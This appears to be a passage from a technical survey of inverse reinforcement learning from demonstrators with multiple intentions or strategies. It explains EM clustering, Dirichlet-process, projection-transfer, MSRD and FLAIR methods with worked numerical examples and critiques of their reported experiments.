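In the E step, the shop cluster gives the mixed walk a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the café cluster gives it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The mixed walk therefore belongs to the shop cluster with probability 0.144/0.240 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.77 for the walk to the right and 0.23 for the walk to the left.

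In the M step, the shop cluster's share becomes (0.77 + 0.23 + 0.60)/3 = 0.53. The likelihood of a cluster is highest when p equals the weighted fraction of its steps that go right. For the shop cluster, this is 3.51 out of 4.8 steps, so p rises to 0.73 and w to 2.01. For the café cluster it is 1.49 out of 4.2, so p falls to 0.35 and w to −1.21. The likelihood of the three demonstrations together rises by 52%, and the next E step separates them more clearly:

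| Demonstration | Probability of shop cluster, first E step | Second E step |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| left, left, left | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| right, right, left | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If the rounds continue, the mixed walk joins the shop cluster, which leaves only the left-going walk in the café cluster. The café weight then falls without limit, as the puddle weight did with a single dry walk.

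The result depends on the starting guesses. If both clusters start at w = 0, every probability in the E step is one half, and the M step gives both clusters the same p of 5/9. They stay identical in every later round, so the learner fits one reward to all three walks. Random starting weights avoid this tie, but in long demonstrations, small differences between the two random policies multiply over the steps. The first E step then assigns most demonstrations almost entirely to one cluster or the other based on arbitrary weights, and later rounds may never undo the assignment.

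### Using the clusters for a new demonstration

When a new demonstration arrives, the learner applies the E-step formula to it once. This takes little computation, since the learner already has a policy for each cluster. It then needs a policy of its own. The value of any policy is a sum over states and actions of how often the policy takes each action, times the reward for it. This sum is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value across the clusters is the best policy for one averaged reward:

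r′(s,a) = Σⱼ P(wⱼ|d) rⱼ(s,a)

The learner solves the environment once, using r′ as the reward. In the corridor example, after the round above, a new walker who takes one step right belongs to the shop cluster with probability 0.70. The averaged weight is 0.70 × 2.01 − 0.30 × 1.21, or about 1.06, so the learner heads for the shop.

Averaging assumes that reward sizes are comparable between clusters, but they may not be. With β fixed, the size of a fitted weight depends on how consistently the demonstrators acted. Suppose the café walkers almost never took a wrong step and their weight came out at −10. Before a new walker has moved, the shop is slightly more probable (0.53), but the averaged weight is −3.6, so the learner would go to the café. A longer demonstration reduces this problem because one cluster soon has nearly all the probability.

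Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the existing clusters, so a walker who wants to reach a door in the middle of the corridor would still count as a mixture of shop and café walkers.

### What the puddle and highway tests found

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the clustering on a 5 × 5 puddle grid with 12 demonstrations, five from an expert who always avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set K to 5, more clusters than there were experts, ran ten rounds of EM and then identified the two experts by hand. The unambiguous demonstrations were assigned to the right expert. One demonstration by the puddle-ignoring expert was ambiguous, and after one round it had a probability of 0.3 of belonging to the puddle-avoiding expert. The five clusters contained only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. The extra clusters did not harm the policies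 in this test, but the method did not determine the number of intentions by itself.

In the highway test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles. The driver avoided collisions and the roadside in "Safe", avoided only collisions in "Student", hit every car but stayed on the road in "Demolition", and hit every car without regard for staying on the road in "Nasty". After seeing recordings of all four styles, the learner received a new Student recording and had to drive in that style. EM clustering gave better results than learning from the new recording alone or fitting one reward to all the recordings.

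The 2011 paper shows these results only as curves, but Vroman's dissertation, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), gives numbers for a similar test with 12 recordings of 60 steps each and K = 5. Value loss is how much less value the learned policy earns than the best policy under Student's reward. It was 1.45 with a single reward for all recordings, 0.32 with EM clustering that used maximum-likelihood IRL in the M step, and 0.44 with EM clustering that used a maximum entropy method instead.

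She also tried five methods in the M step that do not maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Their losses ranged from 1.37 to 1.78, and four of the five did worse than the single reward, so clustering alone was not enough to improve the result. This is probably because the E step scores demonstrations by likelihood, and an M step with another objective can spoil the resulting grouping. All of these figures come from imitating one of the four styles, so they do not measure how well the method handles the other three.

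### Letting the data decide the number of intentions

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the need to choose K by replacing the fixed number of clusters with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that allows any number of clusters. A demonstration joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already in it, and starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a *concentration parameter* α.

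Suppose nine demonstrations form clusters of 5, 3 and 1, and α is 1. The next demonstration joins these clusters in turn with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and has a new reward with probability 0.1. The likelihood can easily change which option is most probable. Suppose the new demonstration has probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2 under the three existing rewards, and 0.05 on average under rewards drawn from the prior. The posterior probabilities are then 0.14, 0.17, 0.56 and 0.14, which makes the smallest existing cluster the most probable.

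The researcher still has to choose α, but this choice restricts the result less than a fixed K does. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 3.1 for 12 demonstrations and 5.2 for 100, and the number inferred from the data can be higher or lower.

Choi and Kim cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they sample from it with two alternating moves.

1. *Reassign a demonstration.* The sampler takes one demonstration out of its cluster and proposes a cluster from the prior above. If the proposal is a new cluster, the sampler draws a reward for it from the prior over rewards. It always accepts the proposal if the demonstration is at least as likely under the proposed reward. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.005 has a 25% chance of acceptance.
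2. *Adjust a reward.* For each cluster, the sampler proposes r* = r + (τ²/2)∇log f(r) + τε, where f is the likelihood of the cluster's demonstrations times the prior, τ is a step size and ε is random noise. The gradient pulls the reward towards values that fit better, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring. A second acceptance test corrects for the bias that the gradient introduces.

The first move changes one demonstration at a time, so it avoids the need for a single draw that fits every task, which made the samplers of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf wasteful. But it draws the rewards of new clusters blindly, and with many features a blind draw will seldom fit. The second move takes one gradient step, whereas EM clustering runs a full IRL procedure for each cluster in every round. On an 8 × 8 grid with three rewards and ten demonstrations of each, Choi and Kim's sampler converged in much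 less time than EM clustering.

For a new demonstration, Choi and Kim average over the old rewards and one extra candidate r̂, which they fit to the new demonstration alone. They weight each old reward by its cluster size times the likelihood of the new demonstration under that reward, and r̂ by α times the likelihood under r̂. Unlike EM clustering, the method can therefore move towards a reward that no earlier expert had.

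The shortcut tends to favour new rewards too much. The exact calculation would use the average likelihood over rewards drawn from the prior, which was 0.05 in the example. A reward fitted to the demonstration will have a higher likelihood than this average. If its likelihood is 0.3, the weight of the new reward rises from 14% to 49%. This matters most for short demonstrations, which many rewards can fit well by chance.

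### Highway drivers and Mario players

Choi and Kim's highway test had three drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove slowly and preferred to collide. The learner received three 40-step demonstrations from each driver, then had to infer the reward behind new demonstrations by one of them. The table shows averages over ten data sets.

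| Method | Value loss, original demonstrations | Clusters found | Value loss, new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each demonstration | 0.52 | none | 0.41 |
| EM clustering, K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM clustering, K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM clustering did worst when K was set to 3, the correct value. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often assigned one reward to drivers who wanted different things. With K = 6, it had extra clusters to separate these drivers, but its average loss was still higher than with no sharing, although the standard error of 0.57 makes that comparison uncertain. In this experiment, incorrect grouping raised the loss far more than correct grouping lowered it. The Dirichlet process reduced the loss from 0.52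 without sharing to 0.35, while EM clustering with K = 3 increased it almost ninefold.

The new demonstrations came from drivers the learner had already seen, so this test does not show how well the method handles a new reward.

The second test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations from each of four players. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, one player only collected coins, another only killed enemies, and the fourth ran for the end of the level. Choi and Kim had only a simulator of the game, so they used an IRL method that does not need the transition probabilities. The Dirichlet process found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's demonstrations in the expert's cluster and split the enemy killer's three between two clusters. EM clustering mixed up more of the players with both K = 4 and K = 8, even after 100 restarts.

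Choi and Kim then tested each learned reward in 20 randomly chosen levels. With the reward for the expert's cluster, the agent collected 21.6 coins and killed 3.1 enemies on average. With the coin collector's reward, it collected about as many coins but killed only 1.6 enemies. The features include events such as collecting a coin or killing an enemy, which mean the same thing in every level, so the weights still apply when the layout changes. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that cluster rewards can be useful outside one fixed map.

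### Two criticisms, checked

One of the two criticisms Mendez and colleagues make of these methods, when introducing their own, is that both learn "a single policy for all tasks" in the inner loop. Read literally, this is wrong. EM clustering has a separate reward and policy for each cluster, and the E step could not separate the demonstrations if the policies were all the same. Choi and Kim also compute separate Q-values for each cluster's reward.

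The remark's underlying point about computation is sound, though, because all demonstrations share one environment. The learner solves that environment once per cluster for each candidate reward, however many demonstrations there are. With 5 clusters and 12 demonstrations, this takes 5 solutions. If each demonstration came from a different environment, the E step would require working out how an expert would act under each cluster's reward in each environment, which would take 60 solutions.

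In the published algorithms, this step also requires all demonstrations to share the same state and action spaces, because the product of πⱼ(a|s) only makes sense if cluster j has a policy for the states and actions in demonstration i. The rewards are weights on features, so they can be reused on a grid of another size. Extending EM clustering to grids of different sizes would require the same features in every grid, the dynamics of each grid, and the extra computation to solve for each cluster's policy in each grid.

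Mendez and colleagues also point out, correctly, that neither method explains how to update the clusters after a new task. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a new demonstration to compute probabilities over the clusters, but leave the weights and shares unchanged. Choi and Kim allow for a new reward, but they do not add r̂ to the set of clusters or increase the size of an old cluster. If two people in a row demonstrate the same new intention, the first demonstration therefore does not help the method learn from the second. Choi and Kim mention rerunning the whole procedure with the new demonstration included, but they want to avoid the extra computation. Neither paper tries adding the demonstration and continuing EM or the sampler from its last state, which would take less computation than a full rerun.

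### Better ways to find the groups

Both methods use the action-level likelihood, under which equally good paths can have different probabilities. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) instead combined clustering with the trajectory-level model. They wrote a single optimisation problem for the rewards and the cluster assignments, which avoids repeatedly solving a maximum entropy problem for each cluster. The objective favours high entropy in the paths within each cluster and low entropy in the cluster shares. Low entropy in the shares keeps the number of clusters small, since two equal shares have an entropy of 0.69, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33, and a single cluster has zero. This preference for fewer clusters can be too strong, and in a few of their runs the method found one cluster where there were two.

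They tested it on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions in two ways, as they had seen people do at a farm's processing line. The arm either picks up each onion to inspect it or rolls its gripper over several at once, which is faster but less accurate. The two tasks share their states, actions, dynamics and features, and differ only in the reward weights.

The new method had a lower value loss than Choi and Kim's, and EM clustering did much worse than either, but the three methods led to almost equally good sorting. When inspecting, the robot removed 3 of 12 blemished onions with the new method's rewards, 2 with Choi and Kim's and 3 with EM clustering's, while the expert removed 4. With the rolling technique, the robot removed 6, 5 and 5, and the expert removed 8. The robot also threw away one good onion while inspecting with EM clustering's rewards, and none with the new method's. Gaps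 of one or two onions are weak evidence for any ranking, but they show that a large difference in value loss need not lead to a large difference in sorting.

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) keeps EM but changes how it starts. It adds up the features along each demonstration, groups the totals with a standard clustering algorithm, and fits an initial reward to each group. In the corridor, the three walks contain 3, 0 and 2 steps to the right, so the first and third are grouped together before EM begins. The shop cluster would start with p = 5/6 instead of 0.6, and EM would change the starting values very little.

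They compared this with random starting weights on 100 random grids, each with three intentions and 100 demonstrations. The average number of EM rounds fell from 17.22 to 3.41, and the time from 137 to 33 seconds. The grouping error fell from 0.13 to 0.03 (where 0 is perfect), and the reward error from 6.75 to 3.70. A learner given the true labels had a reward error of 3.65, so having the labels would have reduced this error very little.

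The two kinds of start led to nearly the same likelihood on new demonstrations, despite the difference in rewards. The usual remedy of restarting EM many times and keeping the most likely result may therefore still give poor rewards. This may also partly explain why 100 restarts did not help EM clustering with the Mario players, although Choi and Kim do not report the likelihoods.

Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments. The warm start saved about 130 minutes of computation per run but did not improve the likelihood. A simpler variant, which used each group's average features as its starting weights, took longer than a random start. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the groups in feature space. Nobody knows the drivers' true intentions, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups are right.

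Grouping by features also depends more on a common environment than the E step does. On a nearly dry grid, a careful walker and a careless one can have identical feature totals, and two equally careful walkers can have very different totals if their grids differ. The E step could in principle allow for this, because it computes how likely each walk is in its own environment.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations entirely by behaviour and infers rewards only afterwards. It trains a neural network to turn each demonstration into a vector, so that similar behaviour gives similar vectors. It then links each vector to its nearest neighbours, finds tightly connected groups and runs ordinary IRL on each group. The method does not need to be given the number of groups, and it works with continuous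 states and actions. It can also take in new kinds of behaviour without full retraining, which addresses the criticism that clusters stay fixed. In the paper's experiments, it grouped demonstrations and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural method that does need the number of groups.

Mone and colleagues argue that when a method learns groups and rewards together, a failure in one spoils the other, and it is hard to tell which failed first. The highway results for EM clustering with K = 3 fit this description. But demonstrators with the same reward can also behave differently. Two walkers who dislike puddles equally may take very different routes because they start from opposite corners. If the method puts them in separate groups, it learns each reward from less data and loses the sharing that clustering was meant to provide.

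Many earlier methods need discrete states because of their inner loop, not because they cluster demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a 2020 project that used EM clustering with 17 discrete features to sort students by their learning behaviour, and criticises the approach as unable to handle large continuous state spaces. The criticism applies to maximum-likelihood IRL with value iteration, which updates every state. The E step needs only the probability of each recorded action, and the M step can use other IRL methods. Snoswell and colleagues cite a version of EM clustering that uses a gradient-based method without a model of the environment.

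### Intentions that change partway through

All the methods above except one of the 2012 approaches assume that a demonstration has one intention throughout. Suppose a walker in the corridor takes three steps towards the shop, changes its mind and takes three steps back, and each intention gives its preferred step a probability of 0.9. Either cluster gives this walk a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.0007. EM clustering would assign the walk to both clusters with a weight of one half each, making both rewards less accurate. If the model allows a 10% chance of a change at each step, a single change in the middle is enough to give the walk a probability of 0.017, about 24 times higher.

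*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) is the exception. It divides the individual observations into groups and gives each group a very simple reward, which amounts to a subgoal. This allows the method to handle tasks that end where they began, such as a round trip. A single reward for reaching a place cannot explain why the agent first left it.

More recent methods model changes in intention explicitly, and several have been used to study animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applies one to mice in a labyrinth and infers an "exploring" intention and a "tired" one, whose reward leads back to the entrance. A single reward for the whole trial would have to explain both the way in and the way out. An exploring mouse was more likely to switch to the tired intention than to go on exploring, and a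 tired mouse usually stayed tired until the end of the trial. The method predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method, DIRL, in both groups of mice.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) still alternates between the E and M steps of EM, but it infers when the intention changes with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. In the M step, it calculates each reward in closed form instead of using the gradient search of maximum-likelihood IRL. The paper presents the resulting rewards as easier to transfer to new dynamics than policies or skills. Such a method also lets a multi-task learner share rewards between parts of demonstrations. If two long demonstrations with different overall aims have a stretch in common, such as the walk back to the entrance, the learner can fit one reward to that stretch from both.

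## Reusing learned policies to learn the next expert's strategy

EM clustering and related Bayesian methods fit all their demonstrations together, whereas Tanwani and Billard (2013), in *Transfer in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Strategies*, learn from one expert at a time. The experts all perform the same task with different strategies, and the learner keeps policies from earlier experts to reduce the computation needed for the next one. The method extends Abbeel and Ng's projection method, a version of their apprenticeship learning algorithm.

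### Moving a mixture towards the expert

A walker in a park can stay on the path, go to a sunny lawn or go to a shaded pond. One feature marks sunny places and the other marks places beside the water, so the feature expectations of any policy are two numbers, which can be plotted as a point. With γ = 0.9, a walker in the sun from the first step onwards would score 10 on the first feature. Reaching the lawn or the pond takes a little time, so in this example the lawn policy is at (8, 0), the pond policy at (0, 8) and the path policy at (0, 0). The three points form a triangle.

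An expert's demonstrations average out at (4, 2), inside the triangle. The projection method starts at the point of some first policy, here the path, and repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the current point from the expert's point, and use the difference as reward weights.
2. Solve the environment for the best policy under those weights, and compute its feature expectations.
3. Draw a line from the current point to the new policy's point, and move to the place on it that is nearest to the expert.
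4. Stop if the remaining distance is within a chosen tolerance.

The path is 4.47 from the expert. Under the first weights, (4, 2), the lawn is worth 32 and the pond 16, so the learner moves along the bottom edge of the triangle to (4, 0), which is 2 from the expert. Under the next weights, (0, 2), the pond is worth more, and the learner moves to (3.2, 1.6), reducing the distance to 0.89. The lawn is worth more again under the weights (0.8, 0.4), and the distance falls to 0.63.

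Once it has these policies, the learner can also compute the closest mixture of them directly. A mixture of half lawn, a quarter pond and a quarter path gives exactly (4, 2). To follow it, the learner picks one of the three policies at the start of each walk, using these weights as probabilities, and keeps to it for the whole walk. The mixture's feature expectations are then the weighted average of the three points, which would not generally be true if the learner picked again at every step.

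The expert may have visited both the lawn and the pond on every walk, while the learner visits at most one on each. Their feature expectations are equal, so both policies have the same value under every reward that is linear in the features.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of features, γ the discount factor and ε the tolerance. The final mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, so three are enough when there are two features.

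### Starting the next expert from stored policies

A new expert is at (5, 4), just outside the triangle. Abbeel and Ng's method would start again from an arbitrary policy. If that policy were the path, it would start 6.4 from the expert. Tanwani and Billard first compute the mixture of stored policies closest to the expert, which is (4.5, 3.5), on the edge between lawn and pond and 0.71 from the expert. If that distance were within the tolerance, the learner would be finished without solving the environment.

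Otherwise, the learner uses the difference, (0.5, 0.5), as its first reward weights. It scores each stored policy by taking the dot product of these weights and the policy's feature expectations, then starts its search for a better policy from the highest-scoring one. Here the lawn and pond policies both score 4. They tie because the line from the closest mixture to the expert is perpendicular to the edge on which that mixture lies.

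Suppose the pond also has a sunny bank further away, and the policy of going there has feature expectations of (5, 5). The first expert's weights never favoured this policy, but it scores 5 under the new weights. Once the learner has stored it, a mixture of 80% bank, 12.5% lawn and 7.5% path matches the new expert exactly.

### When a new policy is worth storing

The learner cannot store every policy. The mini-golf task below has 24 actions in each of 4,536 states, so the number of deterministic policies has more than 6,000 digits. Tanwani and Billard therefore store a policy only if it beats every stored policy by a margin ε under the current weights (this ε is separate from the tolerance for matching the expert). The bank beats the lawn and the pond by 1, so the learner stores it at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1.5 the learner discards it and remains 0.71 away from the new expert.

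Solving the environment only to throw the result away would waste the inner loop, so two cheap tests come first. One compares the new weights w with the weights wᵢ for which the learner has already found the best policy πᵢ. Any policy π worth storing must satisfy two conditions:

w · (μ(π) − μ(πᵢ)) ≥ ε

wᵢ · (μ(π) − μ(πᵢ)) ≤ 0

The upper line is the margin, and the lower line holds because πᵢ is already optimal for wᵢ. Subtracting the lower from the upper gives

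(w − wᵢ) · (μ(π) − μ(πᵢ)) ≥ ε

The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, so each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the difference between two policies has a length of at most √k/(1−γ). Hence

‖w − wᵢ‖ ≥ ε(1−γ)/√k

If the new weights are closer than this threshold to weights already solved, no policy can meet the margin and the learner skips the search. For mini-golf, with ε = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and k = 13, the threshold is 0.05/3.61, or about 0.014. Two weight vectors that each put a weight of 1 on a different feature are 1.41 apart, about a hundred times the threshold. The test therefore detects only near-repeats, which do occur when the search converges and the weights barely change between iterations.

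The other test checks whether any point consistent with what the learner knows could beat the stored policies by ε. In the park, the lawn is the best policy for weights (4, 2), so no policy (x, y) can have 4x + 2y above 32. The pond is the best for (0, 2), so y cannot exceed 8. Within these limits, the highest score under (0.5, 0.5) is 6, at the point (4, 8), which is 2 more than the lawn's. The learner therefore skips the search if ε = 2.5. If ε = 1.5, it searches, finds the bank, and discards it because the real gain is only 1. Because the test ignores the dynamics, it involves only k unknowns, but it can allow a search that has no chance of finding a good enough policy.

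If neither test rules out a better policy, the learner runs value iteration from the best stored policy. The published algorithm never rescales the weights, which shrink as the mixture approaches the expert. Gains measured with these weights shrink too, so a fixed ε becomes stricter late in the search.

### A grid and five holes of mini-golf

Tanwani and Billard first tested their method on a 100 × 100 grid with nine actions, five features and ten experts with randomly chosen reward weights. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Transfer reduced computing time and the number of stored policies. It helped even with a single expert, because later iterations can reuse policies from earlier ones. The error rose slightly with a larger ε and fell sharply with more demonstrations.

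The mini-golf task simulated a robot arm putting a ball on a field with five holes. The states were 81 × 56 ball positions, and the 24 actions combined four directions with six speeds. The 13 features measured the ball's distance to eight wall segments and five holes. The expert was a program that computed optimal policies for 100 random weight vectors and kept one good policy for each hole. The learner trained on 100 demonstrations of each of these five strategies, each 50 steps long, and then had to match 50 random mixtures of the strategies. The errors in the table are average distances between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations.

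| Method | Learning time (seconds) | Stored policies | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 333.5 | 250 | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| ε = 0.1 | 310.5 | 14.2 | 0.972 | 0.778 |
| ε = 0.2 | 188.7 | 12 | 0.971 | 0.797 |
| ε = 0.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 1.025 | 0.794 |

At ε = 0.5 the learner was more than four times as fast as without transfer, but its training error was 14% higher. An error of about 1 means the learner could lose up to about 1 in value, where the best conceivable value is 10. At ε = 0.1 the learner already achieved almost all of the storage saving, but took only 7% less time. Tanwani and Billard attribute the modest differences in time to value iteration being fairly quick on this task even from a random start, and they expect larger savings where each policy takes longer to learn.

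The comparison with 250 stored policies overstates how much the method reduces storage. The total is 250 because, without transfer, the search failed to converge for any of the five strategies and stopped at the limit of 50 iterations for each. By Abbeel and Ng's result, 14 policies per strategy, or 70 in all, would have been enough to keep the same mixtures. Going from 70 to 8.2 is still a large reduction.

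The test errors are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. Suppose the learner misses each of the five training strategies by some distance. If it combines its own mixtures in the same proportions as the expert, it misses the combination by no more than the weighted average of those distances, and usually by less because the errors partly cancel. Sampling noise aside, success on the test strategies therefore follows from success in training. (The test error without transfer did not fall below the training error, for reasons that are unclear.)

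### Policies pass to the next expert, and rewards do not

The learner stores policies and their feature expectations for reuse, not reward functions. It also keeps weight vectors for the two tests, but these are search directions, not estimates of anyone's preferences. For example, the walker at (4, 2) spends twice as much discounted time in the sun as by the water. But after three iterations of the projection method, the next weights are (0.2, 0.6), which would suggest a preference for water if read as preferences.

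No useful reward exists for that expert. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the set of achievable points, so a point strictly inside the set is optimal only if all the weights are zero. Tanwani and Billard accept this and describe such an expert as someone who may pursue different rewards in turn. Their learner can match experts whom no single linear reward explains, but it can transfer only policies to a new environment.

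This limits the method to one task with known dynamics. Tanwani and Billard state that their method uses the same transition dynamics for all strategies. If someone fenced off half the lawn, the point (8, 0) would be wrong, and so would every mixture computed from it.

The test procedure also assumes that a new expert lies within the convex set of the earlier ones, which contains all their mixtures. If the expert lies outside this set, the procedure returns the closest mixture, and the measurable distance between the two serves as a warning. EM clustering provides no such warning because it divides all the probability among the existing clusters. After seeing a large distance, the learner could run the training procedure again to find the missing policy.

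The transfer mainly saves computation. Each new expert must still give enough demonstrations for a good estimate of their feature expectations, and the mini-golf experiment used 100. The stored policies help a little with this estimate, because if the true values are reachable, moving a noisy estimate to the nearest reachable point cannot take it further from them.

A method that matches demonstrators' averages also copies their mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) instead attributes variation between demonstrators to skill rather than taste. It assumes that there is one optimal policy and that each demonstrator has an unknown probability of using it for any given action. The learner tries to recover that policy. Demonstrations alone may not reveal whether two people differ in taste or in skill, so the researcher has to decide which to assume.

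### A shared task reward

Some later work does share a reward between strategies. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, considered people who pursue one goal in different styles, like tennis players who all want to win. Their method, multi-style reward distillation (MSRD), gives each strategy i the reward

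R⁽ⁱ⁾ = R_task + αᵢ R_strategy,i

where a separate neural network represents each term on the right. All strategies share the task reward.

MSRD learns these networks with *adversarial IRL* (AIRL), which avoids solving the environment fully for each candidate reward. AIRL trains a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner's policy trains to earn the reward inside it. The discriminator computes the probability that an action came from the expert as

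D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is the reward network and π the current policy. If exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, then D is 0.75. Training pushes exp(f) up on the expert's actions and down on the learner's, and the policy moves towards actions with high f.

This alone would not separate the task from the style, since the strategy networks could represent the entire reward. MSRD therefore adds a penalty on the size of the strategy rewards. If three strategies need rewards of 5, 4 and 3 in some state, and all αᵢ are 1, the split with the smallest penalty is a task reward of 4 and strategy rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The penalty thus moves what the strategies have in common into the shared network, which learns from everyone's demonstrations, whereas EM clustering learns each reward only from the demonstrations in its own cluster.

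Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum and two strategies for a one-legged hopping robot. The correlation between the learned and true task rewards was 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single AIRL reward. For the pendulum, the strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.779, compared with 0.635 when AIRL learned each strategy separately. The test favoured MSRD because the simulated experts had trained on a task reward plus a weighted diversity reward, the same sum that MSRD assumes.

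The researchers also had ten people guide a robot arm through push, slice and topspin strokes in table tennis. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and its topspin stroke returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for the recorded strokes and 1.284 for copies that the researchers had altered so that the return failed. This difference is encouraging, but a real game has no true reward to compare the learned one with.

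MSRD needs a strategy label for every demonstration, and all strategies must share one environment. It also trains on all strategies at once, whereas Tanwani and Billard's method learns them one at a time.

### Trying a mixture before training a new strategy

Sequential learning returned in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FLAIR. Its main reference list does not include Tanwani and Billard, but the logic is close to theirs. FLAIR handles each new demonstration, without a label, as follows:

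1. Try random mixtures of the stored strategies in the environment, and measure how much the states they visit differ from the demonstration's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
2. If a mixture comes within a set threshold, keep its weights and train no new strategy.
3. If none does, train a new policy and reward with AIRL, and store them only if the policy matches the demonstration better than the best mixture.
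4. Update the shared task reward, the strategy rewards and the stored policies.

FLAIR uses "mixture" in a different sense from Tanwani and Billard. At every time step, it takes one action from each strategy and averages them. If one driver steers left and another steers right, FLAIR with equal weights drives straight on, whereas Tanwani and Billard's learner would go left on half its trips and right on the others. Averaging can create new behaviour, such as a push stroke from topspin and slice. It can also fail badly, for example by driving into a post that both drivers were steering around.

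The feature expectations of averaged actions are not the average of the feature expectations, so FLAIR has to run each candidate mixture, up to 2,000 per demonstration in the pendulum task. Tanwani and Billard's 2013 method only does arithmetic on stored points. Averaging also requires actions to be numbers with a useful average, which north and south on a grid don't have, so FLAIR makes a stronger assumption about the shared action space than the 2013 method does.

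Chen and colleagues add a rule about the rewards to MSRD. If a demonstration has weight 0.25 on topspin, it should be a quarter as probable under the topspin reward as the demonstration that defined topspin. Under the maximum entropy model, its total topspin reward should then be lower by log 4, or about 1.39. The paper presents this rule as a lemma, but the proof assumes the proportion and derives only the corresponding difference in rewards. The rule seems to help in practice, since removing it worsened both the task returns and the match to the demonstrations.

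With ten demonstrations per task, FLAIR created about six strategies for a pendulum, five for a lunar lander and three for a walking robot. Its policies performed the tasks much better than those of AIRL or MSRD, with an average return on the pendulum of −38.5, against −166.4 for the better of the two. They resembled the demonstrations only slightly more closely, with a KL divergence of 4.01 against 4.08. On the likelihood of the demonstrations, FLAIR scored best on the pendulum but below AIRL on the walker and below MSRD on the lander. FLAIR needed 77% fewer episodes to find a mixture than AIRL needed to train a policy of the same quality, excluding three of AIRL's ten policies that never reached that quality.

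A longer test used 100 demonstrations in sequence. FLAIR stored 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker, and its performance held up. But as in mini-golf, almost every new expert was a combination of others, because the researchers had made 95 of the demonstrations by mixing five original policies. Even so, FLAIR stored more than three times as many strategies as it needed for the pendulum.

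The table tennis experiment is better evidence because 28 people chose their own strokes. One person first demonstrated push, slice, topspin and lob strokes, and the researchers prepared 20 mixtures of the resulting policies. Each participant later judged three robot policies without knowing their order.

| Policy | Task score (16 to 80) | Style score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
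| Least close mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch on the participant's strokes | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The closest mixture did best on both scores, although its style score was only modestly better than that of the policy trained from scratch. That policy had only 20 practice episodes, to match the 20 mixtures, and some participants found it jerky. AIRL produced nothing usable in 20 episodes, so all the policies compared were trained by direct imitation with corrections. The experiment therefore supports reusing policies but does not test the learned rewards.

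Chen and colleagues note that with any method of this kind, if the early demonstrations are too similar, the stored strategies cannot represent what later users want, and the task reward reflects the early users' habits. They suggest starting with a varied set of demonstrations, but this requires some of the advance data collection that sequential learning was meant to avoid.

### Stored behaviour in more recent work

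In both MSRD and FLAIR, the robot practises while it learns. In *DROID*, Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues (2023) separate shared and personal parts using recorded data alone, and do so for policies as well as rewards. They report modelling varied demonstrations 55% better on a pole-balancing task. *DROID* is meant for areas such as robotic surgery, where a robot cannot learn by trial and error.

Two recent systems for robot manipulation keep a growing library of learned components without inferring rewards. These components are called "experts", but they are parts of a neural network, not people. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) trains by copying demonstrated actions, and in its problem statement, all tasks must share their states, actions and dynamics. *LiMoDE* (2026) activates a few components at a time and also learns by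 increasing the likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

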